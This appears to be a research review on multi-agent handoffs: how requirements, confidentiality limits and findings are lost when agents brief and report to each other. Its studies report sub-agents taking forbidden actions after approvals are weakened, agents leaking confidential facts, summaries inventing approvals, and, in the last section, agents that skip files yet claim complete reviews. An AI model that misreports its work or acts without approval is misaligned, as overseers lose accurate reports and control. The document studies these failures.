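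Only 39 of the 242 coded traces met these conditions. In one, the supervisor should have given the agent operating Spotify the access token it needed instead of a password. In another, a coding agent entered a clock time in a scheduling field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23, and the testing agent then tested the schedule without first checking the format.

Many of the other traces contained repetitive loops or conflicting settings, which have little to do with who knew what. Ishfaq and Melo had also set aside 258 traces from AG2, because the second "agent" there was mostly a program that ran code. So misjudging who knew what seems to account for a minority of the failures that MAST calls misalignment, or at least of those where a reader can isolate the cause. The exact share is unreliable, because the study was not designed to measure it and 28 of the 39 usable traces came from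 GPT-4o in MetaGPT. Ishfaq and Melo then trained a small model on the 39 questions, but it barely changed, so it is still unknown whether such training helps.

### A requirement that no longer binds

A sub-agent can have the right task and all the facts and still treat a binding requirement as optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send a document to a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review before anyone shares such documents, and nobody has approved this one. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. The brief for the next agent then describes the approval as "a formality that will be completed after" and says it should not block the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

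The brief does mention the approval, so a search for missing facts would find nothing wrong with it. But the approval no longer restricts what the agent may do. To measure this kind of loss, Sun and colleagues describe a binding requirement with four fields, $z = (s, q, o, f)$:

- the stop status $s$, which rules out the action for now
- the prerequisite $q$, which has to be met first
- the owner $o$, the person or body that can settle the matter
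- the fallback $f$, which the agent may do in the meantime

In the address example, the worker must stop editing once more than 60 addresses fail to match (stop status). It needs a decision (prerequisite) from the user (owner), and until it gets one, it can return the list of unmatched addresses (fallback). If the planner writes only "watch out for unmatched addresses", the worker learns that unmatched addresses are a concern but receives none of the four fields.

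### Five ways of rewriting a requirement

Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes with six model configurations from MiniMax, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Each episode had three stages:

1. A reviewer with access to the whole policy identified the unmet requirement.
2. A model wrote a brief, usually under a condition designed to change how it presented the requirement.
3. A separate call to a model played the sub-agent, which read the brief and the goal but not the policy, and chose from a fixed list of actions.

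The reviewer was right in all 1,296 episodes, and the permissions never changed, so any loss must have happened after the review. In 336 control episodes, the brief carried the requirement over in full, and no sub-agent chose a forbidden action. The other episodes covered five families of rewriting. The table shows the main results, with two versions of compression.

| Rewriting | What happens to the requirement | Weakened | Forbidden actions |
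|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop compression | A series of handoffs shortens it | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression with fixed fields | A shorter brief keeps a set structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Plan assimilation | It becomes a detail of a plan already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Convergence | Repeated assurances of low risk surround it | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Ownership deferral | The next agent is left to sort out the approval | 76.7% | 60.8% |
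| Precedent substitution | A similar past case stands in for a new approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |

The briefs contained errors that would be easy to overlook in an office. One compressed brief omitted that a ticket's approval was not transferable, so the approval carried over to a copy of the ticket. Under plan assimilation, a brief presented a document as ready to share once its sensitive passages were removed, although it still needed approval. Under ownership deferral, a brief made an old note look like permission and left the sub-agent to check, without naming anyone who could approve.

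All these tasks are synthetic, and Sun and colleagues designed some of the conditions to put pressure on the requirement by adding deadlines, repeating reassurances or passing an unresolved approval downstream. The 76.7% for ownership deferral therefore measures how often a requirement weakens under that particular pressure, and is weak evidence of how often orchestrators defer approvals of their own accord. The hops in the multi-hop condition were also simulated, because the model wrote out every stage in a single response.

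The results varied widely between models. Including control episodes, the largest Qwen3.5 model weakened the requirement in 16% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning did so in 70%. The rate of forbidden actions ranged from zero with GPT-5.4-mini to 58% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro using extended reasoning. The measurement seems fairly sound. Five other models judged 240 briefs without knowing which condition had produced them, and their majority agreed with the original scoring in 93% of the clear cases on whether the requirement still restricted action. Agreement was much lower, at 65%, on whether the brief still identified an owner.

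### Why weakened requirements did not always lead to forbidden actions

Multi-hop compression weakened more requirements than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. The "Weakened" column describes the text of the brief, while "Forbidden actions" describes what the sub-agent did after reading it. A brief can count as weakened because it has lost some of the fields, even if enough remains to stop the sub-agent from taking a forbidden action.

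The difference seems to depend on what remains in the brief. Briefs in the multi-hop condition lost the stop status in 86% of cases and the owner in 89%, but they lost the fallback in only 54%, so many still offered a safe alternative. In another condition, which Sun and colleagues call "restart state", half the briefs were weakened but all kept the fallback, and sub-agents chose a forbidden action in only 1.4% of episodes. Ownership deferral probably does more harm because it gives the sub-agent a reason to continue, by presenting the approval as something to look into along the way. This explanation is partly an inference, since the study did not measure the loss of each field separately for ownership deferral, and the two conditions used different numbers of episodes (72 and 120).

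The framing of a brief matters too. In a separate test of compression, light summaries weakened 25% of requirements and led to no forbidden actions. Heavily compressed briefs that also suggested a consensus in favour of delivery led to forbidden actions in about 80% of episodes. The test changed the briefs' length, format and framing together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The sub-agent's instructions also affected these numbers. Sun and colleagues told it to treat the brief as authoritative, to choose a safe alternative if the brief explicitly blocked an action, and to proceed if the brief only gave caveats. Under these instructions, changing "must" to "should" leads almost directly to a different action. Sub-agents with more cautious instructions would probably make fewer forbidden choices from the same briefs.

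### Putting the requirement back

Sun and colleagues tested this by changing either the brief or the sub-agent's instructions. They ran each of 64 briefs, nearly all of them weakened, through two sub-agent set-ups, for 128 runs per test. Without repair, sub-agents recognised the requirement as a block in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to 0%.

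The stop label is the most effective single addition to the brief. In a related test, with 64 newly written briefs for each repair, forbidden actions occurred in 81.2% of episodes without a repair. Adding only the stop label reduced this to 0%, adding only the fallback reduced it to 10.9%, and adding only the owner reduced it to 21.9%. Adding only the prerequisite left it at 73.4%, so stating clearly which approval was missing helped little unless the brief also made clear that the action had to wait.

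Restoring everything except the stop label to the 64 original briefs still cut forbidden actions to 7%, so the label isn't the only thing that works. That repair also named the forbidden action and replaced the brief's recommended action with the fallback. The label's strong effect probably depends on the sub-agents' instruction to obey explicit blocks. The researchers could insert the correct requirement because they had it on file, but a real orchestrator that has already lost or misread the requirement can't.

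Changing the sub-agent's instructions worked almost as well in the short run. When Sun and colleagues told sub-agents to check whether the brief showed any authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, and stricter versions of the check brought them to 0%. But 95.3% of the briefs still counted as weakened, the same share as before. If such a sub-agent passed its brief to another agent that did not make the same check, the danger would presumably return.

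### Summaries that keep the facts and drop the limits

Some binding requirements restrict how information can be used. Suppose an employee tells an agent about an appointment with an immigration lawyer and asks it to tell the meeting coordinator only that the employee is unavailable. If the agent passes the appointment to a sub-agent without that restriction, the sub-agent has no reason to keep it private.

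Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, tested how well such limits survive a summary. They wrote 36 short scenarios in areas such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration, with 72 limits in all. Most concerned who could receive a fact or whether an agent could disclose it, and others marked a fact as unconfirmed or as told in confidence. A model checker, GPT-5.5, then decided how well each limit had survived. A limit scored 1 if the summary preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it omitted it. For a set of limits $M$ with individual scores $s_i$, the overall score is the average:

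$$\sigma_b = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i$$

Wang and colleagues scored the facts needed for the task in the same way. With ordinary summaries, GPT-5-mini scored 0.95 for limits and 0.99 for facts. When it was allowed only 25 words, its score for limits fell to 0.69, while its score for facts stayed near 1. DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen3-32B lost even more. Across the three models, between 25% and 39% of limits disappeared completely from the 25-word summaries, while no facts did. The original texts averaged only 29 words, so the models cut the limits first even when they had to shorten the text only slightly.

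It is less clear why summaries drop limits. *Explicit, Not Longer (2026)* points out that systems for compressing an agent's memory have no separate measure of how certain or restricted a statement is, so a qualifier written as ordinary prose looks like padding. Wang and colleagues tested a related idea, that models drop limits because they treat them as background. Changing the label on the limits from "context" to "instructions", without changing the text, had little consistent effect. A better label in the source text is therefore not a dependable way to keep a limit in the summary.

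Once a limit reaches the sub-agent, its wording matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues gave agents the same sensitive information with increasingly strong limits and counted how many of 48 outputs revealed the information.

| Wording of the limit | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
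| A statement that the fact is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| An order not to disclose the fact | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Agents told to "use discretion" still revealed the information in 38% to 73% of outputs. Even a polite request worked far better when it named what to avoid. These counts include only exact phrases and known alternatives. A model that also checked for paraphrases found more leaks, but the same sharp drop in compliance when the instruction was "use discretion". This resembles the effect of the stop label, in that agents mostly respect a limit when the text makes clear what they must not do.

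Some leaks happen without a handoff. A single agent that read the original text with its limits intact still revealed the information in 20 of 48 outputs with GPT-5-mini and 11 of 48 with DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues reduced leaks to zero with both models by attaching to each fact a list of the people who could receive it, but they took these lists from the correct answers. When they reversed the lists, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 outputs, and when 30% of the entries were wrong, it leaked in 11.

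Limits eroded further over three simulated hops when each agent could recall only part of the earlier material. Leaks did not rise steadily, because later summaries sometimes dropped the secret along with the limit. As in Sun and colleagues' experiment, a badly damaged handoff can still end harmlessly. The scenarios and audiences here are also artificial, but the loss was larger when Wang and colleagues applied the same measurement to 493 traces from a dataset that other researchers had written, where the score for limits fell to 0.28 under compression.

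### Approvals and restrictions that nobody gave

Agents can also add rules. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for this in the summaries that agents write during compaction. The tasks were again synthetic, but nobody pressed the agent to misstate anything, and a separate record listed which actions had approval. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, invented a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, and a permission in 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the two AI readers that confirmed these cases read only summaries that a simple rule had already flagged.

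In one case, Ben Mehta had approved renaming a file or record and then withdrawn his approval, but the summary described the renaming as approved with a condition. Chu restarted the agent four times from this summary, and it carried out the renaming twice. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, it never did. Across 120 such runs, removing false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. Chu had not planned that comparison in advance, however, and found a smaller drop in a later set, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. Invented restrictions had less effect. In the planned test, removing them lowered the number of runs in which agents asked for confirmation from 126 to only 119 out of 148, which chance could easily explain.

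These rates are far below those in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The two studies count different errors, and Chu's models are small, but the gap suggests that agents rarely turn a missing approval into permission unless something in the situation pushes them to.

Many of the invented restrictions seem to have come from a vague sentence in the agents' standing instructions, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on tasks that weren't used to design the fix. The agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

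## What is lost when findings are summarised

A sub-agent's report is usually much shorter than the work behind it, so it has to leave things out. Most omissions do no harm. In the address example, the report can leave out the order in which the worker went through the 1,200 records, but the planner needs to know that 84 addresses failed to match, because the user wanted to decide what to do if more than 60 failed.

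### When an omission does harm

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition for telling these two kinds of omission apart. Let $x$ be a situation that the reader of a report might be facing, $C(x)$ the set of actions that are acceptable in that situation, and $\Omega(x)$ everything the reader gets to see. The reader can be sure of choosing an acceptable action if and only if, for every report $y$ it might receive,

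$$\bigcap_{x:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x) \neq \emptyset$$

For the reader of a report to always act acceptably, all the situations that would have produced the same report must have at least one acceptable action in common. A reader with a fixed rule does the same thing whenever it sees the same text, so its action has to be acceptable in every situation that could have produced that text. Conversely, if such an action exists for every possible report, the reader can always take it.

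In the address job, the planner can accept the work if 40 addresses fail to match, but has to go back to the user if 84 fail. The worker's report, "trial run and live run complete", fits both cases, so leaving out the number of failures is harmful because the planner can't tell which action is right. A report that didn't distinguish 70 unmatched addresses from 84 would be fine, since the planner has to ask the user in either case.

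Whether an omission is harmful in Heng's sense depends partly on whether needless questions count as mistakes. If they don't, asking the user is always safe, so the two runs have an acceptable action in common. But the user set a limit to avoid being asked every time, and an agent that asks about everything saves little work.

The planner could also guess. Heng shows that if $k$ situations look identical and each needs a different action, no guessing strategy can succeed more than $1/k$ of the time in the worst case, which is half the time for the two runs above. The planner's average may be much better. If nearly every job stays under the 5% limit, a planner that accepts everything will be right nearly every time, but it will be wrong whenever a job exceeds the limit, which is the case the user set the limit for.

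Neither more reasoning nor more agents help here unless an agent obtains new information. A model that checks the work but reads only the worker's report has no more information than the planner, whereas a query to the database could reveal the 84 addresses. Heng illustrated this with 40 tasks in which three teams changed, undid and reapplied a shared setting, and a model had to name the current value. The model solved all 40 when it was given the last event. Without that event, three different histories looked the same, and the model solved between 12 and 17 tasks, about as many as expected by chance. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes didn't raise the score clearly above chance, but adding one sentence that stated the missing event restored it to 40. The failure without that event is mathematically guaranteed, so the experiment mostly shows that the tasks were easy apart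 from the missing fact.

A report may need to contain very little. Heng proves that a summary is enough to judge every proposed action if it never merges two situations with different acceptable actions. For the 5% limit, it is enough to report whether more than 60 addresses failed to match. If the user raises the limit to 10%, or 120 addresses, that is no longer enough, because "more than 60" covers both 84 failures, which are now acceptable, and 150, which are not.

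Finding the smallest adequate set of facts is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases. Finding an adequate set that need not be the smallest is easier. A designer can find two situations that look the same in the report but need different actions, add a fact that separates them, and repeat until no such pair remains. This requires a complete list of the possible situations and the rules that apply to them, which few real projects have.

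### Facts that went missing in bank compliance cases

In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) counted how often decisive facts remain after a handoff. Their test, Fiducia-bench, contains 100 simulated cases in which a bank must verify a customer's identity and check for signs of money laundering. The agents talk to a scripted customer, look up records, and then approve the request, freeze the account or escalate the case for further review.

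Li and Wang ran the cases with a single agent, with a pipeline of three agents for intake, research and the decision, and with an orchestrator whose sub-agents each had a limited set of tools. Every agent had the bank's full policy in its context, so the facts of a case could be lost in a handoff, but the rules could not. A fact counted as lost if an agent had discovered it but certain keywords were missing from any handoff on the way to the agent that had to act on it. The table covers the facts that had to cross two handoffs in the pipeline and orchestrator setups.

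| Model | One agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 (0%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 (0%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's losses are zero by definition, because it has no handoffs. Qwen's losses are large even though each agent was warned in its instructions that the next agent would receive only its written summary or report. With so few facts, chance could explain some of the gap between 56% and 85%, and the two losses by gpt-4.1-mini are almost no evidence of whether a pipeline or an orchestrator is safer. The keyword check may also have counted some reworded facts as lost.

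In one scenario, a company has a hidden owner, and the agents have to find out who it is, check that person against the bank's lists and escalate the case. With Qwen in the orchestrator arrangement, the agents found the relevant fact in 10 of 25 runs but lost it in 8 of those 10. In those 8 runs, no agent checked the owner or escalated the case.

In the other scenario, the customer's name matches that of a politically exposed person, someone in a prominent public position whom banks treat as higher risk. The date of birth and nationality don't match, so the customer is someone else and the bank should not escalate. The agents discovered the mismatch in 16 of 25 runs but lost it in 14 of those, so the deciding agent saw an unexplained name match and escalated an innocent customer's case.

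Heng's condition fits the second scenario. "The name matches a politically exposed person" could describe the politician or someone else with the same name, and the bank should escalate only for the politician. Li and Wang also count needless escalation as a failure, so an agent can't do well by escalating everything.

The study shows that the facts disappeared, but not how much difference they would have made, because only 8 of 596 runs (1.3%) succeeded overall. Success meant that the agents finished the task, broke no critical rule and escalated correctly. Single agents also failed almost every time. Runs were limited to 25 steps, and in each arrangement between 37 and 54 of about 100 runs ended before the agents had finished. The 85% figure is based on 26 facts, all from the two mirrored scenarios. Both models are also well behind the best of late 2026, and gpt-4.1-mini's low loss rates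 suggest that stronger models lose far fewer facts of this kind when the chain is short.

Li and Wang also point out that Qwen's orchestrator was better than the single agent at finding relevant facts, but then lost them. It found them in 27 of 100 runs, compared with fewer than 20 for the single agent. But with gpt-4.1-mini, the single agent found them in 34 runs and the orchestrator in 16, so dividing the work had no consistent advantage in finding relevant facts.

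### Losses that the next agent can repair

A missing fact matters less if the next agent can find it again. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the effort this takes by interrupting a coding agent partway through a repair and giving the work to another agent. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software faults. They interrupted each run after the first edit, after the first test result, and after the first edit that followed a failed test, if there was one. This gave 181 handoff points.

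The second agent always received the original task and the files exactly as the first agent had left them. KC and Budathoki varied what else it received:

- nothing
- the first agent's full trace
- free-form notes
- notes with fixed fields, such as the files changed, the tests run and what was still uncertain

The first agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, and the second ran on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B or Devstral Small 2. The second agent's median number of steps was 57% to 59% lower with the full trace than with the files alone, and 20% to 46% lower with notes. A typical opening prompt was about 87,000 characters long with the trace, compared with about 10,000 with the notes. Even so, the second agent used fewer tokens overall with the trace than with the files alone, because it had less to investigate.

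The effect on success was smaller. The full trace raised the share of solved tasks by 6 to 7 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma and by 15 for Devstral. Notes raised it by about 10 percentage points for Devstral but by only 1 to 5 for the other two, and those smaller gains could be due to chance. These figures include 61 handoffs where the first agent had already fixed the fault and the second only had to avoid breaking the fix. At the 110 handoffs where work remained, agents with only the files solved 14% to 24% of the tasks, and agents with the most helpful form of information solved 24% to 28%. Gemma did slightly worse at these handoffs with notes than without them.

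Information from the previous agent helped most after a failed test. At that point the files contain a change but not the reason for it, so an agent without notes has to rerun the tests and work out what the previous agent was trying to fix. It can do this because the files and tests are still there. In Heng's terms, each test result is a new observation that helps the agent distinguish between situations that look the same from the files alone.

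The planner in the address example could recover the 84 unmatched addresses in the same way, by running the match again on the original data. If the worker overwrote the original addresses and kept a poor log, they can't be recovered. The planner also needs a reason to check. KC and Budathoki told the second agent to treat what it received as evidence and to check the files before relying on it. Agents without such an instruction may not check, and those in Shekkizhar and colleagues' traces never repeated a query to test another agent's claim.

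### Summaries of summaries

Researchers began studying long chains of model-written text with versions of the telephone game, in which each player passes on what the last one said. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models rephrase, continue or take inspiration from a text 50 times in a row. Texts that started out different tended to become more alike in properties such as toxicity and length, and this tendency was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended.

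In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used small models to translate texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver paid a fine after his load fell off and wrecked a passing car. In the version produced after 100 rounds through Thai, a large rock had hit a small car, and the car had received $50,000 in compensation for it. Stricter instructions and less random word choice reduced the distortion.

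The wording of the instructions also matters when agents retell longer texts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) repeated an earlier telephone game with 15 agents and found that removing an instruction to be as accurate as possible made the meaning decay faster. But these games are limited evidence of what happens when agents hand work to each other. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) points out that most studies of this kind used translation or social content instead of task facts that software can check. The players also receive a finished text, whereas an agent partway through a job has to decide which of its observations to pass on.

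In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) designed an experiment around that decision, using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move. The agent isn't told any of this, or what the goal is. It gets one attempt, called a life, which ends when it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops everything. Its score is the number of marks it has reached, from 0 to 5.

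The rules of every world fit into a 300-character description. With every model, agents that received this description averaged at least 4.6 marks, while agents that received nothing averaged 2.2 or less. All the models could use the rules once they had them, so a low score shows that the agent lacked knowledge. The layout and starting values changed from life to life, so a memorised sequence of moves was useless and only the rules were worth passing on.

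Liu compared four ways of getting through eight lives:

- **One agent:** a single agent plays all eight lives and keeps its whole history. Its average score is $M$.
- **Full record:** a new agent plays each life and reads the complete record of the earlier ones ($F$).
- **Note from the record:** a new agent plays each life from a 300-character note, whose writer could read the complete record ($C$).
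- **Note from a note:** a new agent plays each life from a 300-character note, whose writer had only the previous note and its own life to go on ($R$).

The table compares the last arrangement, the ordinary handoff, with the single agent over lives 5 to 8. "Share lost" is the part of the single agent's gain over an uninformed agent that the chain did not achieve. The last column shows how many lives the single agent needed to match the chain's eighth agent.

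| Model | One agent | Chain of notes | Share lost | Equivalent lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 4.57 | 4.12 | 19% | 4.0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 4.41 | 3.77 | 26% | 4.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 3.07 | 2.40 | 40% | 3.9 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 2.52 | 1.94 | 48% | 2.5 |
| gpt-6-luna | 2.13 | 1.87 | 30% | 3.9 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 2.22 | 1.79 | 39% | 3.0 |

For four of the six models, a chain of eight agents got about as far as a single agent did in four lives. The chains kept improving to the end, but they learned more slowly than the single agent.

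### Which step causes the loss

Each arrangement differs from the next in a single respect, so Liu can divide the total loss into three parts:

$$M-R = (M-F) + (F-C) + (C-R)$$

Here $M-F$ is the loss from changing the agent. $F-C$ is the loss from one compression, in which the writer shortens the full record to 300 characters. $C-R$ is the additional loss from repeated compression, in which each writer works from the previous note.

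Liu tested three models in all four arrangements, running each model on the ten worlds where it had lost the most. The table gives the parts in marks.

| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Replacing the agent with a new one reduced performance little or not at all. With gpt-6-astra, new agents that read the full record did slightly better than the original agent. Summarising the record once in 300 characters clearly reduced performance for all three models. But for the two strongest, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Letting the writer see the full record, without lengthening the note, recovered 82% of the loss for gpt-6-astra and 70% for gpt-6.1-sol. It recovered only 40% for gpt-5.6-terra,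 which was worse at summarising a full record.

These percentages may be somewhat too high, because Liu chose the worlds for their large losses and some of those losses were probably bad luck. Across all 56 worlds, gpt-6.1-sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or about 61%. gpt-6-astra still recovered about 83% on the 29 worlds where Liu tried it.

Liu had a model compare the notes with the list of rules for each world. With gpt-6.1-sol, a rule that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time, but a rule that was missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. In the worlds with the largest losses, the notes mostly recorded what had happened in a single life.

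Liu's explanation is that a note contains conclusions, and some conclusions need evidence from several agents. Suppose three agents in turn each handle 400 addresses and find 28 that don't match. All 84 are on streets the council has just renamed, but no agent sees enough of them to notice. Each assumes these are typing errors and passes on only the number. The fourth agent receives a total of 84 and can't find the common cause, although anyone reading the three logs side by side might see it quickly.

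Giving the writer better instructions didn't solve this. On its ten worst worlds, gpt-6.1-sol averaged 1.65 marks with ordinary notes, 1.98 when Liu told it to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when Liu asked it to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Writing from the full record raised the average to 3.47.

Lengthening ordinary notes to 1,500 characters raised the average to 3.83, probably because they then had room for raw observations as well as conclusions. Doubling the limit to 3,000 characters brought no further gain. Many real reports are longer than 300 characters, so agents may lose less in practice than these chains did, but real tasks also have far more to report than a handful of rules.

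The result also applies to a single agent if compaction builds each new summary on the previous one. Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the agent's context and giving it to whichever agent writes the next summary. This takes up storage but keeps the working agent's context short.

### Why stronger models lose findings on harder tasks

A stronger model lost less in some worlds but not in all. It lost almost nothing in worlds it could work out quickly and more in those that took it several lives. In the 13 worlds where gpt-6.1-sol reached the goal within two lives when playing alone, the chain of notes lowered the score by only 0.03 marks. The chain lowered it by 0.62 marks in the 20 worlds that took the model three or four lives, and by 1.01 in the 23 that took longer or that it never solved.

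In worlds built around machines, such as the one with the dials and lamps, the four weaker models averaged only 1.2 to 1.9 marks even with their full history, so they had learned little that a note could leave out. Their largest losses were in worlds about tools, care and trade, which the two strongest models handled with little trouble.

So each model loses most from summarising on problems it can solve only by combining evidence from several attempts. A better model can solve some of these in one attempt, and a short note can then state the answer. But it also begins to make progress on harder problems where no single attempt is enough. If users respond to better models by delegating harder work, the losses could persist even though every task from last year has become safer to delegate. Liu's worlds are small and artificial, so the size of the loss may not carry over to real projects,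 but the reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to those worlds.

### Documents damaged by repeated editing

Agents also hand over work by passing on the document itself. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested how well documents stay intact when this happens. It used DELEGATE-52, a set of 310 editing environments from 52 fields such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every edit comes with an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model might split an organisation's ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the merged ledger matches the original, so software can score the result by comparing the two.

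Each edit took place in a new session, where the model saw only the current documents and the new instruction. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 81% of the content, Claude 4.6 Opus 73% and GPT 5.4 about 72%. On average, the 19 models preserved about half. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly.

Most of the damage behind these averages came from occasional large mistakes rather than gradual decline. Round trips that lowered a document's score by at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the damage. Only 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs contained such a round trip, compared with 55% of GPT 5.4's. Many documents therefore came through nearly intact while others lost a great deal, and success in a short test is a poor predictor of performance on a longer job. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits,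 but after 20 GPT 5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi K2.5 to 64%.

Models damaged longer documents more. GPT 5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% of those ten times as long. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for editing files and running code. The models scored an average of six points lower with the tools than without them, although GPT 5.4 lost only three.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test. It says that the test's tool set-up was simple and that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking the work between steps. The scores are also likely to become outdated quickly. GPT 4o preserved 15% of the content, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o, preserved 72%. Models released since then have probably improved further.

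Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept the right number of items but got some of them wrong. The stronger models' errors can be harder to detect. In the address database, a simple count would reveal that 30 customers were missing, but not that 30 customers had the wrong house number.

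## Sub-agents that report success they did not achieve

A report can make false claims as well as leave out true ones. Suppose the worker in the address example tells the planner "1,200 addresses corrected, all changes logged", and part of this is wrong. The planner reads the same sentence whether the worker trusted a faulty tool or made the result up.

### Four ways to arrive at the same sentence

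| Case | What the worker did | Where the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | The database tool returned "1,200 records updated" but had saved only 1,150. The worker repeated the number. | Only in the database |
| Stopped early | The worker corrected 900 records, ended its run and reported on the whole job. | In the trace, which contains 900 edits |
| Inferred | The worker saw log entries for the first 20 changes and assumed that the log covered the rest. | In the trace, because the worker never opened the finished log |
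| Invented | The worker never switched logging on. | In the trace, which contains no logging step |

A worker that stops early falsely reports success only if it leaves this out of its report. "900 of 1,200 corrected, ran out of time" would be honest and useful.

Someone with access to the trace could catch the last three cases by comparing the trace with the report. The mistaken worker's trace agrees with its report, so someone has to check the database itself to catch that case. Real incidents often mix these cases.

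### Tools that fail without an error message

Agents can easily be misled when a tool returns a wrong answer that looks normal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often they notice. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service. In most trials, the test software introduced a single fault. Three kinds of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an explicit error. A fourth let the call succeed but altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

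A model that didn't know whether there had been a fault then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with an altered result. The second figure probably overstates how often agents noticed the alteration, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials where the call had worked.

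The altered results had little effect on what the agents did. About 60% of these runs left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model, close to the 63% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. Kraishan points out that when an agent only reads a wrong value, the error changes its report but not what it does to the environment. In a chain, the next agent works from that report.

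Neither more reasoning nor a reminder to check every result helped the models notice problems. Across three pairs of models, the versions with extended reasoning noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the versions without it, although they changed their next action more often. Two Claude models detected about 60% of altered results with or without the reminder. These were small or older models, and an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as not noticing.

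*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines faulty responses that are well formed and internally consistent, so checking the response alone can't reveal the fault. For example, if the postal register returns a real postcode that went out of use last year, the worker can't tell from the postcode that it is out of date.

### Reviews that skipped files

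*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of agents that stop early. Its test, OverclaimBench, consists of five review tasks. Agents audited a billing service's security, reviewed a company's cloud set-up, decided whether a payments service was ready for release, vetted a set of mathematical proofs, and planned a software team's work from its backlog. Each task involved between 100 and 519 files, which all fitted into every proprietary model's context window. The prompt asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review, which gave them an obvious place to admit a gap.

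Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off, in each set of files. Before running any agents, they recorded which lines a reader would need to read to find each defect.

Software then worked out from the trace which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if a single line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context, which is a very lenient standard. Among the runs that met it for every file, 17.8% had still read less than half of the lines. For runs that missed at least one file, a model checker compared the final report with the list of unread files and classified the report as claiming a full review, not mentioning the gap, or admitting it. The last three columns of the table are shares of these incomplete runs.

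| Model | Opened every file | Claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
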